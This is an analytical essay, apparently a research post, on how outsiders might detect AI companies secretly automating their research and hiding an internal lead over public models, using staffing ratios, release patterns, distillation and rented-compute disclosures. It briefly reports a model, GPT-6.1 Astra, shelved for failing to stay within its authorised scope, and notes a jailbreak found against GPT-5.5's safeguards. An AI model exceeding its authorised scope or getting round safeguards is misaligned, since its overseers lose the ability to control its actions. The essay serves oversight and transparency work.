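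| Quarterly revenue | Last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2026 | 86 times |
| Code contributed per engineer per day | 2024 average to third quarter of 2026 | More than 45 times |
| Internal use of Claude, at customer prices | January to September 2026 | More than 250 times |

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In April, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, had exceeded its spending on staff that month, excluding stock compensation. An outsider who saw only the first row would have thought the company was eager to hire people.

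Total headcount also includes people who don't do research. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Many of the new jobs were for serving customers. In September 2025 the company planned to triple its staff outside the United States and expand its applied AI team fivefold that year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). If half of its roughly 1,000 staff at the end of 2024 had been researchers and engineers, their number could have fallen from 500 to 300 while the total still grew fivefold. The technical teams actually grew, but outsiders know this mainly because Anthropic published a study of its own workforce.

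OpenAI's plans are similarly ambiguous. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2026 that the company would slow its hiring sharply because it could do more with fewer people. In March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to 8,000 by the end of the year. Both could be true if the company would otherwise have hired even more.

The figures on internal use are more informative. Anthropic reported that use passed payroll in April and rose 250-fold between January and September, which means it doubled every month on average. If growth was steady, September's use was about 30 times April's, and so about 30 times April's payroll. But growth may well have been uneven, for example if most of it came with one new model, and the true multiple could then be far from 30. The published summary gives no dollar amounts.

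Customer prices also make internal use look more expensive than it is. Anthropic earns $6.84 of revenue per dollar of serving costs, so in the month when its internal use, valued at customer prices, overtook its payroll, running the models cost about 15% of payroll. That use includes work by sales and operations staff, so only part of it is research.

The rise in code per engineer overstates the effect on research even more. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while each engineer was contributing 45 times as much code. Claude can produce code easily, and many lines may do little to improve a model.

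Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had a reason to present these figures favourably. It told investors that the compute it uses internally "compounds these gains". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that the securities regulator's staff may ask a company to substantiate such claims before it lists. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the regulator hasn't judged the document's accuracy.

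If Anthropic had wanted to hide its research automation, it could have reported its headcount and left out its internal use of AI. Investors would still have seen revenue per employee rise up to 17-fold, but they could have attributed that to a popular product. Anthropic would not have needed a cover story for its headcount, because a growing staff doesn't look suspicious.

### Ratios that would reveal more

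Internal use is most informative when compared with something that grows with the company. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute a company uses to run models for itself with the compute it uses to run them for customers, since ordinary growth should raise both. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, while its internal use, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Internal use started from a low base, but the company's growth alone can't easily explain a gap that wide.

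The ratio of a company's internal AI use, valued at customer prices, to its payroll shows how much it relies on AI compared with people. Outsiders can estimate this ratio for OpenAI. By mid-August, its researchers each used an average of at least $940 of agent time a day at customer prices, or about $28,000 a month. If they earned $25,000 a month in cash, which is a guess, their agent use had already passed their pay. But a company that cut its prices by 40% would also cut the ratio by 40%, even if its agents did just as much work. A count of tokens or the actual cost of running the models would be harder to distort.

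Research compute per researcher would show whether each person was directing more work. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If headcount grew at a steady rate, it rose about 2.5-fold over the same year, so this spending per employee roughly doubled. Larger training runs could explain the whole increase. Outsiders would also need the number of researchers, which they can only approximate from LinkedIn.

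Chan and colleagues also propose the capital share of research spending as a measure, which is the percentage of all research spending, including wages, that goes to compute. They think it would be easy to calculate because companies already track research spending for budgets and tax. But it may not change much at a leading company. If a company spent $5.9 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff, the share would be about 86%. Dismissing half the staff would raise it only to about 92%, and a rise in chip prices could have the same effect.

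Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect figures on the division of compute and the capital share confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals, because rivals could learn a lot from one company's figures. For now, companies decide who sees their own figures. US rules generally require listed companies to report their number of employees each year, but don't specifically require them to report how much they use their own models.

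## Keeping public releases on a steady schedule

A company that said nothing about its staff or its internal use of AI would still have to sell models, which outsiders can buy access to and test closely on benchmarks. But outsiders can't test the models it keeps for its own researchers. If AI was speeding up its research, the company could keep releasing modest improvements at its usual pace. Public charts would show a normal trend while its internal models pulled ahead, and the company wouldn't have to say anything false.

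Safety testing has had the same blind spot, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* pointed out in January 2025. Companies and outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before launch. That timing makes sense for dangers that come from customers, but a thief could steal a model, or an employee could misuse it, before its release. If a company announces its models only on release, the public is exposed to those risks without knowing it.

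### How the gap opens

If a company's internal models start level with its public ones and then improve faster, the internal-public gap after a time t is:

gap = (m − 1) × g × t

If public models improve at rate g and internal models improve m times as fast, then over a period of length t the public models gain g × t and the internal models gain m × g × t. The gap between them is (m − 1) × g × t.

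The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, gives a convenient value for g. Epoch AI estimates that the best public models have recently improved by about 15 points a year. Suppose a company's internal models improve three times as fast for six months. They gain 22.5 points while the public models gain 7.5, so the gap is 15 points, or a year of public progress.

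| Internal speed-up (m) | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 1.9 times | 3.4 points | 6.8 points | 13.5 points |
| 3 times | 7.5 points | 15 points | 30 points |

The gap seems much smaller when measured by how long ago the company had an equally capable model internally. In the threefold example, the public model released in month six matches what the company had internally in month two. The company could truthfully tell a reporter that its public models were only four months behind its best ones, although public models would take a year to improve that much at their usual pace. To judge a claim that a company is "a few months ahead", outsiders therefore need to know how fast it was progressing during those months.

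The formula also leaves out the time companies normally spend testing a finished model. An ordinary delay of four months would add 5 points to every figure in the table. A speed-up would probably be gradual, though, which would make the gap smaller. If m rose steadily from 1 to 3 over the six months, it would average 2, and the gap would be 7.5 points.

The company could also let its public models improve 1.3 times as fast as before, and the gap after six months would still be 12.75 points. Outsiders might notice that progress had sped up, but they would have trouble proving it. METR had Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, but its estimate of the speed-up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

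### Smaller models trained on a stronger one

A company hiding its lead still has to release something every few months, and developing a separate line of weaker models would take researchers and chips. Distillation requires far fewer of both. The company trains a smaller model on the outputs of its strongest one, and the smaller model gains some of the strong one's ability and takes a fraction of the compute to run. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that a company whose research is secretly speeding up could presumably sell small, cheap models that match its rivals' best public ones, while keeping most of its chips for research.

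This would remove several other signs. Customers would get lower prices and faster answers, and outsiders would expect the opposite from a company that was taking chips away from its customers. Outsiders would also underestimate the company's unexplained compute. In the earlier example of a company with 1.7 million chips, they calculated that about 579,000 were serving customers. If the company had quietly switched to a model that needs half the arithmetic, the real number would be about 289,000, and outsiders would overlook about 290,000 chips that it could use for research.

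A cheap model that performs surprisingly well could mean that the company has a much stronger one to train it on, has become better at building small models, or distilled a model already on sale. All three are common, so outsiders can't infer much from the model's performance.

A company can also hold back a single skill. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models for anyone to download, said it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, relays the company's statement that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". Anyone who tested the model would have measured only the level of skill Moonshot had decided to release, and Moonshot could have chosen not to tell them so.

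### Managers who smooth their earnings

Listed companies have long smoothed their profits in a similar way. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed about 20 in depth. About 97% of the executives preferred smooth earnings to bumpy ones when the underlying cash flows were the same. To get smooth earnings, 52% said they would sacrifice a small amount of their firm's value, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. The reason they agreed with most often was that investors see a firm with smooth earnings as less risky.

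The closest parallel is how executives meet earnings targets. When surveyed, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to reach a target, and 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that sacrificed some of the company's value. Only about 8% said they would alter accounting assumptions. Auditors can challenge an accounting choice, but they have little standing to challenge a business decision. Similarly, anyone who repeated a benchmark test could expose an AI company that had published a false score, but nobody audits a decision to postpone a launch.

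A hidden lead can also serve as a reserve. A company that was 15 points ahead and then stopped making progress could keep up normal releases for a year, just as some managers set profits aside in good years to use in bad ones.

The comparison has limits. The executives described what they would do, which may differ from what they had done. Profits that a manager holds back must eventually appear in the accounts, whereas a lead in capability can keep growing without appearing anywhere. Executives smooth earnings to please investors, but investors in AI companies currently reward fast progress, so an AI company would be more likely to smooth its releases with regulators or rivals in mind.

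### Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2025, most researchers Transformer quoted thought the companies' internal models were one release ahead of the public ones. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it, reportedly including the US National Security Agency. Outsiders offered at least three explanations for the restriction.

The most natural explanation for holding Mythos back was that it was too good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 appeared to be about as capable as Mythos at such attacks, or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public anyway, and relied on safeguards that make the model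 refuse dangerous requests. The institute took six hours to find a jailbreak, or way around those safeguards, that worked universally. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly check the final version. So the danger was real enough to justify caution, though the companies responded to it differently.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had a competing model to sell, preferred a commercial explanation. He spoke of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters. Others suspected that Anthropic didn't have enough chips. Leaks had described Mythos as larger than the company's Opus models, so it presumably cost more to run, and a commentator known as roon said Anthropic had so much demand that it had to do odd things to reduce it.

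All three explanations could be true at once, but each implies a different time for Anthropic to release the model: when its safeguards were ready, when new chips arrived, or when the publicity had served its purpose. Under any of them, Mythos could also have been worth more to Anthropic's own researchers than to its customers. But Anthropic announced the model, so outsiders at least knew that the gap existed.

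Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders couldn't inspect the tests, and the explanation resembles the excuse imagined in the forum essay, where a company blames its model's reward hacking.

Outsiders could still check whether OpenAI acted as though the explanation were true. A model that exceeds its authority also endangers the company's own systems, so OpenAI should have restricted its staff's use of it too. It had put similar restrictions on an earlier version of Astra in August, which makes the explanation more believable. If OpenAI's researchers turned out to have been using GPT-6.1 Astra freely, the explanation would be much less believable.

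OpenAI released another model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. Mowshowitz judged from benchmarks that it was roughly as good as GPT-6.1 Sol after accounting for its size. Someone who followed only OpenAI's releases, and not the press reports about Astra, would have seen nothing unusual that month.

### Measurements of unreleased models

The best evidence about the size of the gap comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic gave METR its scores for unreleased models. Three of these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

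Anthropic's document on a released model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included the unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Anthropic may not have wanted to hide anything, but the ordinary delay before a release made the trend look closer to normal to the public than it was.

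The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 also gives a rough idea of the gap. At 15 points a year, an extra 0.2 over one year comes to about 3 points, or about ten weeks of public progress. The two estimates probably came from somewhat different calculations, and the newest model could be further ahead than the year's average implies. Still, a 3-point lead is modest and fits the view that the companies are about one release ahead.

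Insiders describe a larger gap than METR does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the Axios article based on conversations with more than two dozen people, reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Nobody quantified the gap. These accounts are consistent with METR's if the new models are only slightly better on the easily checked tasks in Anthropic's index and much better at a few difficult tasks.

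It is also unclear how large m is. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be above it. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

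OpenAI has published a different internal measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, reported how well its models, including some it hadn't released, predict text they haven't seen. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. On OpenAI's scale, which uses the logarithm of perplexity, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the company says it has seen transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity at scores below 0.8, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Scores improved much faster in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation.

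These scores would be a poor guide to the gap by themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart and the later model was far more useful. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. A company could therefore open a wide gap without its scores changing. However, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

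### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Outsiders have also seen what the unreleased models can do in mathematics, where answers can be checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents running on a non-public system had solved part of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The project involved 10,000 AI systems and $15 million, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. In October, OpenAI posted hundreds of solutions to open problems. Pachocki wrote that the company had been giving its models such problems for over a year, and that the important results began coming one after another when it upgraded to a model with a score of about 0.76.

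On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with an internal version of Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

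Alpöge's published timeline begins on 6 October, and the version of Claude he used was still unreleased when he announced the proof, so that version was at least six weeks ahead of Anthropic's public models.

They are weaker evidence of the gap in ability. A company can run its model on one problem with far more chips than any customer could afford, and a released model might do nearly as well with the same budget. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do. To tell whether a result came from a better model or from more compute, an outsider would have to spend a similar sum running a released model on the same problem.

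### What works against holding back

Rivals' releases put the most direct pressure on a company that is holding back. Once GPT-5.5 was on sale, anyone could buy a model about as good at hacking as Mythos from OpenAI, so Anthropic's restriction on Mythos protected fewer people and lost the company more customers. Companies also compete over research results. In October, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve certain hard problems. Anthropic published its own disproof and dated its discovery to 16 October. A company that had waited another month to publish would have lost the credit.

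But a rival's release only forces a company to match what the rival has released. A company with a hidden lead of 15 points could wait about a year for competitors to catch up at the usual pace, releasing just enough in the meantime to stay level with them. So the pressure weakens as the hidden lead grows. Competition would also fail to force releases if all the leading companies held back together, for instance under an agreement to slow down.

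Competition can even give a company a reason not to release a model. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in spring 2026 that China was running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" on American models. Competitors can't copy a model this way if they can't use it.

The risk of losing revenue is the next pressure to keep releasing products. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Revenue pays for chips, so a company that let its products fall behind would eventually have less compute for its research.

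The revenue lost by holding back a model matters less while chips are scarce. If customers are already using every chip set aside for them, a company with a better model could charge more but not sell much more. Investors' money can also replace revenue for a while. The $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November would pay for more than four years of compute at its spending rate in the first half of 2026, though the company has since committed to spending far more. A company can also earn money from a model without releasing it. Some of Mills's interviewees want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, which would sell products built with them for business, science and mathematics. If those products earned enough, lost revenue would be little reason to release the models.

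Money is less likely to keep staff quiet if they want credit for their work. Alpöge said that his result had come together late on a Sunday night, and that he had then asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it. He wrote that there was "a constraint to respect", without saying what it was. Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, and he published on the Friday. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes him taking responsibility for the timing and saying that he "just could not live if I waited even longer". A company would struggle to keep an employee quiet about a historic result for a year if he could barely wait a week to announce it.

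Few employees have a result like that, though. A better way of training a model has no prize attached, and rivals would benefit from it immediately, so a researcher who discovers one already expects to keep it secret. Wanting credit also depends on having done enough of the work to claim it. Alpöge steered the proof towards a promising approach, but he said Claude far outpaced him near the end. If an AI system found the problem, solved it and filed the answer in a company database, no employee would feel the company was withholding their life's work.

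The last pressure is the jump that outsiders would see when the gap closed. At 15 points a year, a company that releases a model every three months gains just under 4 points with each release. A model 15 points better than the last one would be a step four times the usual size. A commenter on the forum essay doubted that progress would be so abrupt. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look abrupt outside, if capabilities improved faster while the company released models as often as before.

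A jump reveals a hidden lead only after the fact, and a company could avoid one. If its internal progress returned to the normal rate after six months, it could close the 15-point gap over two years by releasing models that improved 1.5 times as fast as before. Outsiders would see a moderate acceleration and date it to the wrong years. Even a sudden jump could have an innocent cause, such as a much larger training run, which is how some people explained the jump at Mythos. A company that never intended to sell its best model wouldn't produce a jump.

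## Running the work on other companies' computers

A model that a company never sells still has to run on chips, often in another company's data centre. AI companies rent much of their compute because building enough data centres of their own would take too long and tie up too much money. An outsider who finds a data centre and estimates its power use would also have to work out whose models are running there and what they are being used for.

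### What a building doesn't reveal

Elon Musk's company xAI opened the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its model, Grok. SpaceX later bought xAI. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). A satellite photograph taken that June would probably have looked much like one taken in April, even though a different company was using the chips.

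Chips at the neighbouring site, Colossus II, are harder still to attribute, because several companies use the site at once. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 there while renting part of the capacity to customers (quoted in Willison, 2026). By June, Anthropic's deal covered about 325,000 chips across the two sites. If 220,000 of them were in Colossus 1, about 105,000 were in Colossus II. Attributing all of Colossus II to xAI would then have overstated xAI's chips and understated Anthropic's by about 105,000.

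Knowing which company rents a data centre doesn't reveal what it uses the chips for, but the landlord's engineers can see more than a satellite can. A large training run makes thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Serving customers sends data in and out of the building all day, with traffic following the hours when people are awake. Research agents are harder to recognise because running them takes the same kind of computation as serving customers. The main difference is that their requests come from the company's own systems, which shows up in network records but not on the electricity meter.

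The bill wouldn't reveal automated research either. Anthropic pays SpaceX a monthly fee for capacity at Colossus 1, so the fee would stay the same if Anthropic gave a fifth of the chips there, or 44,000, to research agents instead of customers.

### Code names and shell companies

Data-centre developers were secretive long before anyone worried about research automation. They want to buy land before sellers raise the price, keep their plans from rivals, and delay local opposition. They often give the project a code name, apply for permits through a little-known subsidiary and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Eric Bonds of the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres had signed such agreements.

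In June 2025, the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, approved the sale of 290 acres near Tucson for a data centre called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wouldn't name the company that would use it, and county staff had signed non-disclosure agreements. In July, the local news site Arizona Luminaria obtained a 2023 county memo that named Amazon's cloud division. In August, Tucson's council voted unanimously against the project.

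Meta's largest data centre came to light partly through its need for electricity. In autumn 2024 the utility Entergy asked Louisiana's regulator to approve three gas-fired power plants, mainly for a single customer in a rural parish. Meta, whose subsidiary there was called Laidley LLC, confirmed in December that it was the customer and would spend $10 billion on the site.

The county's 2025 permit for Colossus 1's gas turbines also went to a little-known company, the xAI affiliate CTC Property LLC. Memphis city council members complained that they had learned of the project only when it became public in June 2024. But the name on the permit hid very little, because Musk wanted publicity for the building.

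A project of this size needs land, water and power from public bodies, which keep records that reporters can request, so the secrecy tends to last for months or a couple of years and usually ends before the first chip arrives. However, reporters learn only which company is behind the building. If it is Amazon or another cloud provider, outsiders still don't know which of its customers will use the chips, and by then no further planning hearing will require the provider to say.

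### The deal in SpaceX's prospectus

Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal in May without giving its price or length. SpaceX published both two weeks later, on 20 May, because it was about to sell shares. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion and reports that an Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed the monthly figure.

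SpaceX had its own reason to publish the figure. Its AI division had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in a single quarter, and a tenant paying $15 billion a year was the best available evidence that the loss would shrink. So a tenant that wants secrecy has to consider what its landlord may want to tell investors, as well as what it has to tell its own.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the regulator, but gave no figures. It released the public version on 26 October, more than five months after SpaceX released its own. By then the deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity.

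Cape Fear Advisors also describes what SpaceX didn't disclose. On 29 May, the regulator's staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the contracts themselves. SpaceX answered that they were ordinary business and that it didn't depend on them. It said either side could leave with 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". By the end of October, SpaceX hadn't named Anthropic in any filing since its prospectus. If the companies had signed their deal a few months later, after the share sale, outsiders might have seen only a percentage with no customer named.

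### The 10% rule

That percentage comes from a US accounting rule. A listed company must disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue and must give the amount, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Companies under common control count as one customer, and so does the whole federal government. The securities regulator used to require companies to name a customer of that size if losing it would seriously damage the business, but dropped the explicit requirement in 2020.

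SpaceX reported that "Customer B" provided 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* took this figure as a sign that the customer was Anthropic. SpaceX's total revenue was $7.8 billion, so Customer B paid about $1.5 billion. That fits two months at a reduced fee, since two months at full price would have cost $2.5 billion.

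In the third quarter, Customer B's share rose to 34.5% of $14.575 billion, or about $5.03 billion. Three months at the published price would have cost Anthropic $3.75 billion. A careful reader could therefore have guessed on 22 October, four days before Anthropic's prospectus came out, that the deal had grown by about a third. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg named Anthropic as Customer B a week later, citing one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment.

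The sum also nearly matches the $5.0 billion that, according to Rijo, Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the same quarter. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that most of this expensive short-term compute came from SpaceX. If so, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's $9.86 billion compute bill for the quarter, and outsiders could tell that the compute bought with that half was in Memphis.

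A less famous customer can stay unidentified when a filing lists it only by a letter. SpaceX also had a "Customer A" with 16.6% of third-quarter revenue, or about $2.4 billion. Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) suggests that this could be US government agencies combined, which provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. But SpaceX's revenue had grown by 161% in a year, so if the government's spending had stayed level, its share would have dropped to about 8%, below the threshold. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). A full quarter at that price would be about 19% of revenue, so Customer A could also be Google if its payments had not yet reached the full rate, but the filing doesn't show which customer it is.

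Cloud providers do sometimes name their customers. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a firm whose main business is renting out AI chips), said in its March 2025 prospectus that 62% of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. But Microsoft wasn't necessarily the one using the chips. CNBC had reported in 2023 that Microsoft was renting from CoreWeave to make sure OpenAI had enough computing power. Google's position is more complicated still, because it rents chips from SpaceX and also rents chips to Anthropic.

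The rule works best when the customer is large relative to the provider. At SpaceX, a customer reached the 10% threshold in the third quarter by paying about $1.5 billion. Amazon's sales were about $180 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so a customer would have had to pay it about $18 billion that quarter to reach the threshold. Anthropic could have paid its entire compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 to Amazon without reaching 10%.

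Even very large cloud providers reveal some information through their backlog, which is the value of contracts that customers have signed but not yet used. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the $578 billion backlog that Amazon's cloud division had at the end of September. A contract of that size noticeably raises the backlog even if the customer isn't named. In June 2025, Oracle disclosed a cloud deal that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, without naming the customer. Within about a month, press reports had identified OpenAI, and Sam Altman had confirmed the deal.

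### What Anthropic listed and what it left blank

Anthropic's prospectus named its main suppliers of compute. This table combines the October terms, which Tom's Hardware compiled, with the higher Google minimum from the 2 November amendment.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some already running | Only if there is a default |
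| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2026 to 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2026 to 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2026 to 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
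| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion, with no fixed sum | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Anthropic also expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google-designed chip capacity between 2028 and 2031.

The October version left out the total, and its table of contractual obligations was completely blank, as it had been in the confidential draft and five confidential amendments, according to National Law Review. Third-quarter revenue and other recent figures were also blank. The article says Anthropic may not have finished its quarterly accounts by the filing date, and doesn't suggest that it was hiding bad results.

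Outsiders tried to fill the gap. In September, Reuters had reported, citing a leaked confidential draft, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. When the public version appeared, Muppidi and Hirsch reported a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites the same figure from MarketWatch.

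A week later Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion. That total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in contracts because they have no fixed sum. The newspapers' tally had included such contracts, so the comparable figure was between $1,045 billion and $1,070 billion. Outsiders who added up every contract they could see had missed about a quarter of the spending. Part of the gap may come from deals that Anthropic signed or enlarged late in October, but Anthropic also mentioned contracts in its prospectus without describing them.

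Once Anthropic had filled in the obligations table, it came to only about $320 billion. The total also covered other leases and contracts, so a reader who checked only the table would have missed nearly two-thirds of it.

The amendment of 10 November raised Anthropic's total compute commitments to $900.9 billion and set a payment timetable, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $39 billion a year. Outsiders therefore know in advance that its compute spending will rise by about 80% within a year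 if it pays what it has promised.

Anthropic never disclosed how the spending divides between types of chip, how many megawatts each supplier provides, or which sites are used for research. An outsider can therefore trace the spending to nearly every large supplier and still not know where Claude is working on its successor.

### How well trackers can assign compute

Independent trackers try to link this spending to specific data centres. Epoch AI, the research group that created the automation scale Anthropic uses, keeps a public list of the largest AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company announcements. It often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible from above. It names each site's owner and, where it can, its users, and rates its confidence in those names. When it launched the list in November 2025, it estimated that the listed sites held only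 about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

Converting a power estimate into a chip count adds more error. Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kilowatts of capacity per chip (300 megawatts divided by 220,000 chips). A tracker who knew the site's power exactly but assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, as a site with newer chips that use more power might need, would have estimated 150,000 chips, about a third too few.

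Outsiders can also estimate the number of chips from prices. At $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 chips, Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $3,850 per chip each month. At the same price, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 806,000 chips. If the added chips were newer and cost 50% more each, the total would be about 646,000. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer without knowing which chips SpaceX is adding.

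Both methods are much better at estimating a company's total than at working out how a shared site is divided among its tenants. Epoch AI can be confident about a campus that one company uses and publicises, such as Meta's in Louisiana. But a cloud provider's ordinary data centre may have thousands of tenants who change from day to day, and photographs and permits would not show an AI company taking over another tenth of it. Trackers usually learn of such a tenant when one of the parties announces the contract.

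A published contract may not appear where someone tracking these deals would look for it. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that CoreWeave disclosed its multi-year deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, in a press release but in none of its regulatory filings. The reverse also happens. TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining firm that now builds AI data centres, recorded a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus in a July filing. Someone who followed only Anthropic's filings or only its suppliers' would have missed some of this information.

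### What renting costs the company

Renting computers makes it harder to tell where an AI company does its research and what any one building is for. It adds almost no extra cost, because AI companies would rent anyway. Renting does much less to hide how much a company spends. To hide its spending, a company would have to stay private and rent only from cloud providers that were also private or were too large for the 10% rule to matter. Few providers of either kind could supply enough chips, and the largest ones build competing models.

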